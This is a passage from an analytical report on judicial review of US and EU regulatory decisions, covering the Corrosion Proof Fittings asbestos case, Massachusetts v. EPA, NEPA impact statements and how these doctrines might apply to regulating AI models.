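In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a unanimous panel struck down most of the ban. Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, treated the Act's "substantial evidence" requirement as a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

His main objection was that EPA had compared only two outcomes, no further regulation under the Act and no asbestos manufacture. The Act listed measures between those two, including limits on particular uses and warning labels. Smith held that EPA should have started with the mildest measure and worked upwards, calculating costs and benefits at each step. EPA had considered five kinds of ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had also refused to compare the ban with a workplace that used the dust controls already available, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was. EPA replied that no level of exposure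 was free of risk, but Congress had not asked it to eliminate risk.

The words "least burdensome" support Smith's view that milder measures must be considered, but give less support to his demand for a separate calculation at every step. He accepted that Congress had not required an "exhaustive, full-scale cost-benefit analysis", but his procedure comes close to requiring one.

EPA had also declined to assess the products that would replace asbestos. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the ban would save, and Smith thought EPA's work on them was its best. But an engineering study commissioned by EPA warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. EPA never estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result. For water pipes, the likely substitutes included PVC, and EPA had elsewhere estimated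 that PVC plants might cause up to twenty cancer deaths a year. Smith contrasted this with the fraction of a life a year that banning asbestos pipe would save. The comparison is unfair because the estimate covered the whole PVC industry, not just the extra pipe, but EPA had not estimated the deaths the extra pipe might cause.

After the hearings closed, when it was too late for anyone to challenge the results, EPA estimated exposure to several products from measurements of similar activities. For gaskets, these estimates accounted for almost 80 per cent of the claimed benefits.

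Smith also objected to how EPA treated time. EPA had presented versions of its figures that discounted the costs but not the lives saved, and he held that it must discount both or the comparison would be skewed. He added that it should discount from the date when someone falls ill, which for asbestos may be decades after exposure. EPA had also counted costs and benefits only up to 2000 and called any later lives saved "unquantified benefits". Smith accepted that benefits nobody can measure may decide a close case, but he would not let EPA use them as a "trump card" when it had left most of them unquantified by choosing such a short period.

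### The cost per life of banning asbestos pipe

EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, depending on the price of substitutes. Smith calculated that this was about $43 million to $76 million per life. The cost per life was even higher for roof shingles, at $72 million to $106 million, because banning them would save only a third of a statistical life.

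Smith described the three lives as saved over thirteen years. According to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, an economics paper on EPA's decisions, the agency's estimates covered the cancers that thirteen years of exposure would cause, many of which would appear much later. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. It treats the three lives as undiscounted, as Smith did in this calculation, and keeps the total cost the same except in the third row, where the cost triples.

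| Assumption | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's calculation: 13 years | 3 | $43–76 million |
| 39 years, with all the costs at the start | 9 | $14–25 million |
| 39 years, with costs continuing at the same rate | 9 | $43–76 million |
| 13 years, deaths 30 years after exposure, discounted at 3% | 1.24 | $104–184 million |
| The same, discounted at OMB's 10% | 0.17 | $745 million–1.3 billion |

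A longer period helps EPA only if the costs fall over time, for example if substitutes get cheaper. EPA could have estimated that fall, and Smith was right that thirteen years was too short to show it. The discount rate matters far more. At 10 per cent, a death thirty years away counts for about a seventeenth of a death today, so a regulator using that rate could hardly ever justify a rule against a slow-acting carcinogen.

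The result also depends on whether one assesses the whole ban or each product's ban separately. By EPA's undiscounted figures, the whole ban cost only about $2 million to $4 million per life saved, because the cheap ban on brakes offset the expensive bans on pipes and shingles. OMB had wanted separate figures for that reason, and it was right on this point, because the average gives no reason to ban pipes if the brake ban alone would save most of the lives.

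### Asbestos law after 1991

Smith sent the rule back and left in force only the ban on new uses and on products that were already off the American market. EPA could have written a better analysis and tried again, as OSHA did with benzene, but EPA never did. It did not try to ban another existing chemical under this power for the next twenty-five years. Many officials and environmental groups concluded that the Act itself made bans impossible. Rothschild disagrees. She calculates that EPA could have shown that the benefits exceeded the costs using information it already had, and she blames politics for its failure to try.

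In 2016, Congress amended the Act to bar EPA from considering "costs or other nonrisk factors" when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome", although EPA must still consider costs, benefits and at least one alternative when it chooses what to do about the risk. In return for the change on costs, Democrats accepted that federal rules would override more state ones. Rothschild thinks they made a bad bargain, because EPA still needs the data on harm that it failed to produce in 1989.

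In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States, with deadlines spread over several years. The ban does not cover asbestos already in homes and schools. Chemical companies objected that it went too far, and a steelworkers' union and health groups that it did not go far enough. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reports that the Trump administration considered rewriting the rule but dropped the idea in July 2025. The administration defended the rule in court, where EPA's lawyer told the judges that if the agency could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see which chemical it could ban, according to ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' group and one of the challengers.

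The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge on 19 November 2026 without considering the merits. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had proved standing. The trade associations' opening brief had not identified any member or explained how the ban injured it. The court refused to consider sworn statements that the challengers filed after the hearing, and it found the health groups' fears of greater exposure too general, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, and that the same court struck down the 1989 ban.

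The asbestos rule escaped close scrutiny because its opponents filed a poor brief, so the court's decision does not show that EPA has learned to write an analysis that satisfies judges. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had cancelled a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. EPA had judged the chemical's risk as a whole instead of use by use, and had ignored the protection that workers get from safety equipment. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that the methylene chloride ruling could unsettle EPA's approach as much as the 1991 decision did.

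### Shareholder elections and mercury

Courts have also reviewed costs and benefits under vaguer statutes. In 2010 Congress authorised the SEC to let shareholders put their own board candidates on the ballot papers that a company sends out. The SEC gave this right to shareholders who had held at least 3 per cent of the votes for three years. It expected these shareholders to save on printing and postage, and companies to perform better under stronger oversight. Business groups replied that companies would spend heavily opposing the candidates, and that unions and public pension funds would use the threat of a contest to win concessions.

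No statute required the SEC to show that benefits exceeded costs, but it did have to consider the rule's effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". It had not estimated what companies would spend on contested elections, although data on past contests existed. He was also unpersuaded by the two studies the SEC relied on for its claim about performance. The criticism about the missing estimate resembles the airbag case, where an agency ignored something obvious. The criticism of the studies is harder to defend, because the studies conflicted and Ginsburg chose between them himself.

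*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Congress had told EPA to regulate them if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding and that it would consider cost later, when setting the limits. It estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the measurable benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants would be only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment needed to meet the limits would also reduce soot and other pollution, which brought the estimated total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

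The Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that no one would call it "appropriate" to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. He did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis in dollars, and he did not decide whether the benefits from reducing soot counted. EPA had not relied on those benefits in its first decision, so under the 1943 *Chenery* rule its lawyers could not rely on them in court. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought it was enough that EPA had considered cost when it set the limits. EPA's rule stayed in force while the agency reconsidered, and in 2016 the agency reached the same conclusion after considering costs.

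### Whether judges should review the numbers

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's review of regulations under President Obama, defends this kind of judicial review in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017). He argues that an agency should give the court a good explanation when its rule's costs exceed its benefits. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), argue that judges are capable of checking these analyses and should require them. The asbestos case supports their argument, because without the figures for each product, nobody would have noticed that most of the benefits came from one part of the ban, or that EPA had never counted the people who might die because of worse brakes.

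Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reply in *Priceless* (2004) that harms without a market price tend to be left out of the calculation, and that discounting makes future deaths look trivial. EPA's mercury figure of $4 million to $6 million supports them, because it counted only IQ losses in children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught. EPA could not put a price on the other effects. A 1980s rule on leaded petrol also supports them. Rothschild found that it passed OMB's test because drivers would save money on car maintenance, and that the health benefits EPA could price would not have been enough.

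John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, makes a different criticism in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015). He examined six financial rules and concluded that nobody could reliably quantify their effects. He expects judicial review to encourage agencies to hide their judgments behind guessed figures. His argument fits *Business Roundtable* well, because any estimate of how shareholder candidates affect a company's performance would have been very uncertain.

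The critics are right that easily counted effects get too much weight, but the asbestos ban is weaker evidence for this than they often assume. If Rothschild is right, EPA could have counted many of the missing benefits and chose not to. Courts can fairly require an agency to count what it can and compare obvious alternatives, but they have much less reason to reject a rule because its total omits a benefit that nobody can price.

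### An unlikely catastrophe

Suppose a regulator wants to require safeguards on powerful AI models to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. All the figures here are invented. The safeguards cost $500 million a year and halve the chance of the disaster. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and the yearly benefit is half the original probability multiplied by $10 trillion:

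| Yearly chance without the rule | Yearly benefit | Benefit compared with cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | 10 times the cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | equal to the cost |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 million | 1 per cent of the cost |

The regulator cannot determine which row is correct by testing a model. If the regulator had to prove that benefits exceed costs, it would probably lose to a developer that could document every dollar of the $500 million. If the court instead accepted any probability the regulator chose, the duty would hardly restrain it. The regulator could more honestly publish the break-even probability, one in 10,000, and explain why it believes the real chance is higher. A cost-benefit duty would be more useful for comparing safeguards, because if two safeguards reduce the chance of disaster equally, the cheaper one is better whichever row is correct.

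## The greenhouse gas petition: reasons for not acting

A regulator that does nothing about a danger usually leaves its critics with no decision to challenge. One way round this is to petition for a rule, which any interested person may do under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that refuses must normally explain why. In October 1999 nineteen organisations petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused, and more than seven years after the petition the Supreme Court held that the law did not allow EPA's reasons for refusing.

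### From petition to refusal

The petitioners included Greenpeace, Public Citizen and solar energy associations. They relied on a section of the Clean Air Act under which EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that its administrator judges to contribute to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA's chief lawyer had concluded in 1998 that the agency could regulate carbon dioxide, and his successor repeated this two weeks before the petition arrived. Fifteen months after receiving the petition, EPA asked for public comments, and it received more than 50,000. It denied the petition in September 2003, under a new president.

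EPA gave two reasons for not acting, both described in the opinions in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). It now believed that the Act gave it no power to address climate change, and it said that using such a power would be unwise anyway. On the second point, it cited the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and had reported that a causal link between greenhouse gases and the observed warming could not be "unequivocally established". EPA also thought that regulating cars alone would be piecemeal, would conflict with the President's programme of research and voluntary measures, and might make it harder to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

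Massachusetts, eleven other states and several cities joined the challenge. They lost in the D.C. Circuit but won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four.

### Standing to sue over the climate

EPA argued that climate change harms everybody, so nobody had the particular injury that standing requires. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, needed only one challenger with standing and chose Massachusetts, which owned much of its coast. According to uncontested sworn statements, the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimetres in the twentieth century and was already covering some of that land. American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so standards for new cars would slow the harm even if they could not stop it. Stevens added that Congress had given challengers a right to contest this kind of refusal. He also thought a state deserved "special solicitude" from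 the courts because it had given up powers, such as making treaties, that it might have used to protect its territory.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the Act treats states and private challengers alike. One of the state's experts had predicted that sea level would rise by 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer map used to estimate the lost land had an average error of about 30 centimetres. New American cars accounted for less than 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and other countries' growing emissions would probably outweigh any reduction. Roberts thought the majority had never shown that the standards would save any of the land whose loss it counted as the state's injury.

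Roberts's point about the land is hard to answer, since nobody could say how much of the coast the standards would protect. But under his approach, the more widely a harm spread, the harder it would be to challenge. Stevens quoted a warning from an earlier decision that "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody".

Justices have since been less receptive to special solicitude. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states had no standing to complain that the federal government was arresting too few migrants. It distinguished the Massachusetts case on the ground that it concerned a petition for a rule, and three justices suggested that lower courts should stop relying on special solicitude.

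### Why the policy reasons failed

Stevens held that courts can review an agency's refusal of a petition to make a rule, but that this review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". Such refusals are less common than decisions not to prosecute, and they depend more often on law than on facts. The agency must also explain them publicly.

Justice Stevens rejected EPA's first ground, that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate greenhouse gases. The Act defines an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the air, and carbon dioxide is one.

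EPA's second ground failed because, under the Act, the decision had to turn on whether these gases contribute to pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger people. If they do, EPA has to regulate. It could decline only if it found that they do not, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. Voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations were irrelevant to that question, however sensible they were as policy. Scientific uncertainty might have been relevant, but only if it was so profound that EPA could not form a judgment, and EPA had to say so. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether EPA had to find a danger, or whether policy concerns could affect what it did if it found one.

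Justice Scalia, dissenting with the same three colleagues, argued that nothing in the Act required EPA to form a judgment whenever someone filed a petition. Congress knows how to set such a requirement, he wrote, and had once given the Labor Secretary 120 days to decide certain complaints. Since the Act did not limit the reasons for postponing a judgment, he argued, EPA could rely on those that agencies ordinarily consider. EPA had also quoted the National Research Council at length on uncertainty, and he could not conceive of what else the majority wanted it to say. He would have deferred to EPA on the meaning of "air pollutant", and he complained that the majority's reading covered everything airborne.

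Scalia is right that the Act does not list permissible reasons for waiting. But if any sensible policy reason were enough, the word "shall" would have little force, because an administration that disliked regulation could always find one. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because although EPA had stressed the lack of unequivocal proof, Congress had amended the Act in 1977 to endorse the leaded petrol ruling, which let EPA act before it was certain. His argument for deference would also fail today, since the Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

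Later in 2007, the D.C. Circuit cancelled the refusal in a short order, *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), and sent the petition back to EPA. In 2009, after the petitioners had waited ten years, EPA answered the question in the Act by making the endangerment finding that it repealed in 2026.

### Inaction that courts leave alone

Most challenges to inaction fail much earlier. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case, began when prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to act against this use of the drugs, which it had approved only for medical purposes. They feared that untrained staff would cause a slow and painful death. The FDA replied in writing that its jurisdiction was unclear, and that it would in any case use its discretion not to intervene.

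All nine justices ruled against the prisoners. Justice Rehnquist, writing for eight of them, held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. He reasoned that an agency must decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and that it knows more about this than judges do. He added that an agency doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. Congress can override the presumption by setting guidelines for enforcement, as it did in a law that told the Labor Secretary to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue if he found probable cause. The Court left open whether judges could review a refusal based only on the agency's belief that it lacked jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its statutory duties.

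Justice Marshall agreed with the result but would have reviewed the FDA's reasons and found them adequate. He noted that the Administrative Procedure Act may have required the FDA to give those reasons. If so, an agency can owe a written explanation that no court will examine. His approach would rarely change the outcome, because he accepted that a shortage of resources is normally a good enough reason. But it would let people sue over enforcement decisions, which Justice Brennan observed that hundreds of agencies make every day. Goldberg (2017) concludes that courts should modify the flawed line between action and inaction rather than replace it.

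Critics who challenge an agency's general failure to do its job face a different obstacle. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservation groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the Bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and the Bureau had discretion over how to keep the land suitable. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, feared that judges would otherwise supervise the daily management of public land. He contrasted the Bureau's duty with a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain regulations. A court could order the agency to issue them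 but could not dictate their content.

The FCC was also the defendant in the leading case on delay, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*. It had taken years to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The D.C. Circuit kept the case open and made the FCC supply a timetable. It also listed the factors that courts still use to judge a delay:

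- The time an agency takes must be governed by a "rule of reason", and any timetable in the statute may help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic matters.
- The court considers the harm to those who are waiting, and whether hurrying one decision would displace more important work.
- The challenger does not have to prove bad faith.

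The factor about other work can defeat even a strong claim. In 1991 the same court refused to order the FDA to act on a generic drug maker's applications, although the agency had missed a statutory deadline, because an order would only have moved them ahead of competitors' applications. Petitioners sometimes win, however. In 2004 the court gave the federal energy regulator 45 days to answer a petition about dams filed more than six years earlier.

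An agency that refuses a petition in writing therefore opens itself to a challenge that it could avoid, at least for some years, by not replying. If EPA had not answered the 1999 petition, the states would first have had to sue over the delay, and winning that suit would have got them only a reply.

### The petition on AI-generated campaign material

Public Citizen tried the same method on AI in July 2023, when it petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. That law forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), Public Citizen wanted a rule clarifying that this ban covers malicious deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated video or audio that shows a candidate saying or doing something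 they did not. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that 52 members of Congress supported such a rule and also wanted disclaimers on AI-generated advertisements.

The FEC refused on 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. It said that the law is "technology neutral" and already applies to frauds committed with AI, and it confirmed this in an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without adding to it. Torchinsky and Roberts report in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* that the vote to refuse was 5–1. In a separate statement, Commissioner Cooksey argued that the FEC had no authority to make the rule Public Citizen wanted. In another, published by the Federal Election Commission (2024), Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard pointed out that more than a dozen states had passed their own laws that year.

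A court would probably have treated the FEC's refusal more leniently than the Supreme Court treated EPA's. The Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the official notice of the refusal, cites a regulation that lets the FEC consider policy, its resources, and whether Congress should change the law instead. Most of EPA's reasons would have fit that list, but the Clean Air Act ruled them out by requiring EPA to regulate once it found a danger. Campaign law gives the FEC no similar instruction about deepfakes.

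The FEC's reason still leaves a gap, because the ban on impersonating an opponent binds only candidates and their agents. An independent group may escape it, whether it uses a deepfake or any other technology. But the gap is in the statute, so the FEC could not have closed it by rule, which supports Cooksey's view.

Courts review the FEC's refusals. In 2017 a judge found the FEC's reasons for rejecting a petition about presidential debates inadequate. The FEC rejected the petition again with fuller reasons, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2020. No similar lawsuit seems to have followed the deepfake refusal. In spring 2025, departures left the FEC with fewer than the four members it needs to adopt any rule, so it could not have granted a new petition.

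### Failure to act in EU law

EU law sets a clearer timetable for challenging silence. Under Article 265 TFEU, a challenger first calls on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the challenger has two more months to sue. An express refusal counts as a position, so the challenger can then go to court only if they can seek annulment of the refusal.

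Member states and EU institutions can sue over any failure to act that breaches the treaties. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legislative deadline for adopting scientific criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. Private challengers can generally sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them, or that would have concerned them directly and individually. They also cannot force the Commission to use a discretionary power. When Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, complained in the 1980s that the Commission had not taken France to court, the Court of Justice held that the Commission was free to decide whether to do so.

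The EU's AI Act adds a formal way to warn the Commission about a model. The Act provides for a scientific panel, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to it for two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.

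After informing a board of member states' representatives, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, including by demanding information and evaluating the model. Article 90 does not require it to investigate, reply to the panel, or explain a decision to do nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but a preamble cannot make an investigation mandatory. The panel has been able to issue alerts only since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, and no alert appears to have become public.

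### Who could demand reasons about a dangerous model

Suppose tests suggest that a released model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the responsible US agency leaves it on the market. Anyone could petition the agency for a rule and demand written reasons if it refused. If the statute told the agency to regulate models it judged dangerous, those reasons would have to concern the danger, not trade policy or competition with China. But only a petitioner with a concrete injury could challenge inadequate reasons in court. Someone who instead asked the agency to enforce an existing rule against that one developer might get a written refusal that no court would review.

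In the EU, the panel could send a fully reasoned alert and receive no answer. A member state or the European Parliament could call on the Commission to act, but the Commission could satisfy Article 265 by saying that it would not act. Legislators could improve on this by requiring the Commission to answer every qualified alert in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date. Member states could enforce that duty in court, as Sweden did over the missed deadline for chemicals, but the Commission could still conclude that the model was safe enough.

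## Environmental impact statements: from a nuclear plant to an oil railway

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, applies when federal agencies propose to act, whereas the states' greenhouse gas suit challenged EPA's refusal to act. Before an agency builds, funds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement. The requirement also covers private projects that need a federal permit.

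The statement must describe the project's effects, its unavoidable harms, and the alternatives. It must also compare short-term uses of the environment with its long-term productivity, and identify any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency normally publishes a draft and asks other agencies and the public for comments. Under rules from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, the final version had to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft had neglected and give the agency's response. But NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision.

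### From Calvert Cliffs to a ski resort

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American nuclear plants, did as little as it could under the new law. Under its rules, staff prepared environmental statements, but licensing boards could ignore them unless someone raised an environmental objection at the hearing. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged these rules.

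Judge Skelly Wright, who later wrote the leaded petrol opinion, held in the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that courts could make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. He wrote that the commission could not "sit back, like an umpire", and wait for the parties to raise environmental issues. It had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, an account from the time, notes that the commission had until recently studied only radiation. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* records that the commission licensed no nuclear plants for eighteen months while it rewrote its rules. The Calvert Cliffs plant still got its operating licence in 1974.

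Some scholars doubt that Congress expected judges to enforce NEPA. Without Wright's ruling, outsiders could have done little about a poor impact statement, just as they can do little about a poor system card.

The same court went further in two later nuclear cases. It faulted the commission's hearing on radioactive waste for not testing the evidence thoroughly enough, and the review of a plant in Michigan for not examining energy conservation as an alternative. The Supreme Court reversed both rulings in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Justice Rehnquist held that judges could not add procedures, and that an agency need not investigate every alternative someone mentions. Opponents must say enough about an alternative to show why it deserves study. This rule is fair to agencies, but it favours opponents who can afford experts.

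A dispute over a proposed ski resort settled how little NEPA requires of an agency's final decision. A developer wanted to build the resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service, which manages the land, compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. In its impact statement, it predicted that 31 of the 75 species it examined would decline, and that smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces in new buildings nearby would push air pollution above state limits unless somebody acted. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service could not issue a permit without a complete plan to reduce the damage.

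In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the harm in enough detail for readers to judge how serious it was, but it did not have to adopt any of them. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones, so the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire local herd of mule deer would be lost.

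Stevens thought the statement was still useful because it warned others in time to act. The county, which had power over wood stoves, could plan for the smoke before anyone built a house. A statement that binds nobody is therefore most useful when someone else has the power to act on it.

### The Uinta Basin Railway

The Uinta Basin, mostly in Utah, is about the size of Maryland and holds large reserves of waxy crude oil. Producers truck it out over mountain roads in heated tankers. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties applied to build an 88-mile railway from the basin to the national network, mainly to send more of this oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast.

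The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings on its draft statement and received more than 1,900 comments. It published the final version in August 2021. In the Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the final version was more than 3,600 pages long. Justice Sotomayor described it as a 600-page report with appendices and replies to comments.

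The board studied the railway's effects on wetlands, air quality and wildlife. It expected about four to ten trains a day, and estimated that the extra oil would cause greenhouse gas emissions equal to 0.04 to 0.1 per cent of the global total. The upper figure is about Sweden's share. But the board did not examine in detail how more drilling would affect the basin, or how more refining would affect communities on the Gulf Coast. It said that it had no authority over wells or refineries, and that the law obliges railways to carry any goods on reasonable request.

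The board approved the line in December 2021. One member dissented because he thought the board could refuse a railway whose whole purpose was to increase oil production. Environmental groups sued, as did Eagle County, Colorado, where the oil trains would run beside the Colorado River. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the board could foresee the drilling and refining and should have studied them more closely. It cancelled the statement and the approval. It also found unexplained errors in the board's analysis of the existing track through Eagle County, but the railway's backers did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding.

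All eight justices who took part ruled against the D.C. Circuit. Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency decides how deep, broad and long its statement should be, and that courts should accept those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency must study the effects of the project in front of it, including pollution that travels elsewhere, but it need not study separate projects that may follow, even foreseeable ones, especially if it has no power to regulate them.

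Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on a narrower ground. They read NEPA as requiring only information that an agency could act on, and they concluded that the board could not lawfully reject a railway because of what other companies did with its cargo. Sotomayor added that an agency must study environmental harm more broadly if it has wider powers to prevent it.

Her reasoning was enough to decide the case, and it better explains what a statement is for. Under Kavanaugh's approach, an agency that could refuse a project because of its consequences might still leave those consequences out of its statement if they came from someone else's project. He also wrote that a court need not cancel an approval over a flawed statement unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. That will be hard to show when the agency wanted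 the project from the start. This test also requires judges to guess what the agency would have done, which the Supreme Court declined to do for the SEC in 1943.

Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomed the ruling because they think some lower courts had turned a duty to study projects into a means of defeating them. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, was struck by how suddenly the Court had made sweeping deference a "bedrock principle". A year earlier, it had stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. Kavanaugh distinguished the two by saying that judges decide what the word "detailed" means in NEPA, while which details a particular statement needs is mostly a question of fact. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified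 the old standard, modified it or announced a new one.

### Length, delay and accuracy

Kavanaugh blamed the lower courts for much of the delay in American construction. He argued that agencies afraid of losing in court take longer and write more. CEQ reported in 2020 that final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. For statements completed between 2010 and 2018, agencies took an average of 4.5 years from announcing the study to making a decision, with a median of 3.5 years.

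In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and normally gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limits exclude appendices. By Sotomayor's count, the railway report would have been at least twice the permitted length, but the board could have kept its 3,000 pages of appendices.

Agencies won about 80 per cent of the 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 that the Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permits, examined in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. The win rate suggests that most judges were less aggressive than Kavanaugh implied. It does not refute his argument, though, since agencies may win so often because they write defensively, and a builder can lose years even if the agency wins.

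Whether the forecasts come true has received much less attention. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), checked 239 forecasts from 29 American projects. Fewer than a third clearly matched what had happened, but few were plainly wrong, largely because so many were too vague to test. Buckley (1991) examined only testable, quantified predictions from Australian statements and put their average accuracy at 44 per cent. The predictions were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected. Both studies are old, but NEPA still does not generally require an agency to check its forecasts afterwards, so an agency has little reason to write one that someone could later prove wrong.

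### The worst-case rule

Harms that are unlikely but would be disastrous are the hardest to forecast usefully. CEQ's 1978 regulations addressed this problem. They covered cases where an agency lacked important information about a project's harm and could not obtain it, or could obtain it only at exorbitant cost. An agency that still wanted to proceed had to include a "worst case analysis" in its statement and indicate how probable the worst case was.

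The leading case on the rule concerned a proposed oil port at Galveston, Texas. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit held that the statement had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay. The government objected that such an accident was unlikely. The court replied that the agency should state the probability in its analysis, and that it could still approve the port afterwards.

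In 1983 CEQ proposed to drop worst case analysis for harms that were not reasonably foreseeable. Nicholas Yost, who had led the drafting of the 1978 regulations, objected in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983). He argued that the analysis matters only for improbable disasters, because nobody would approve a nuclear plant with a 60 per cent chance of melting down. A probability threshold would therefore exclude the cases the rule was meant to cover. He recalled that nuclear regulators had long dismissed the most severe class of accident as too improbable, until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. He also thought the burden was small, since fewer than five published court decisions had involved the rule in four years.

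CEQ withdrew that proposal, then decided to abolish the requirement itself. It argued in the Federal Register (1985) that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, so the inquiry has no natural end. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told CEQ that no one knew how to do a worst-case analysis because the rule had no link to the disciplines that study uncertainty. CEQ also cited a case about spraying herbicides on federal forests, in which a court had ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write an analysis that assumed the herbicides caused cancer. The Bureau maintained that no credible data supported this assumption at any dose.

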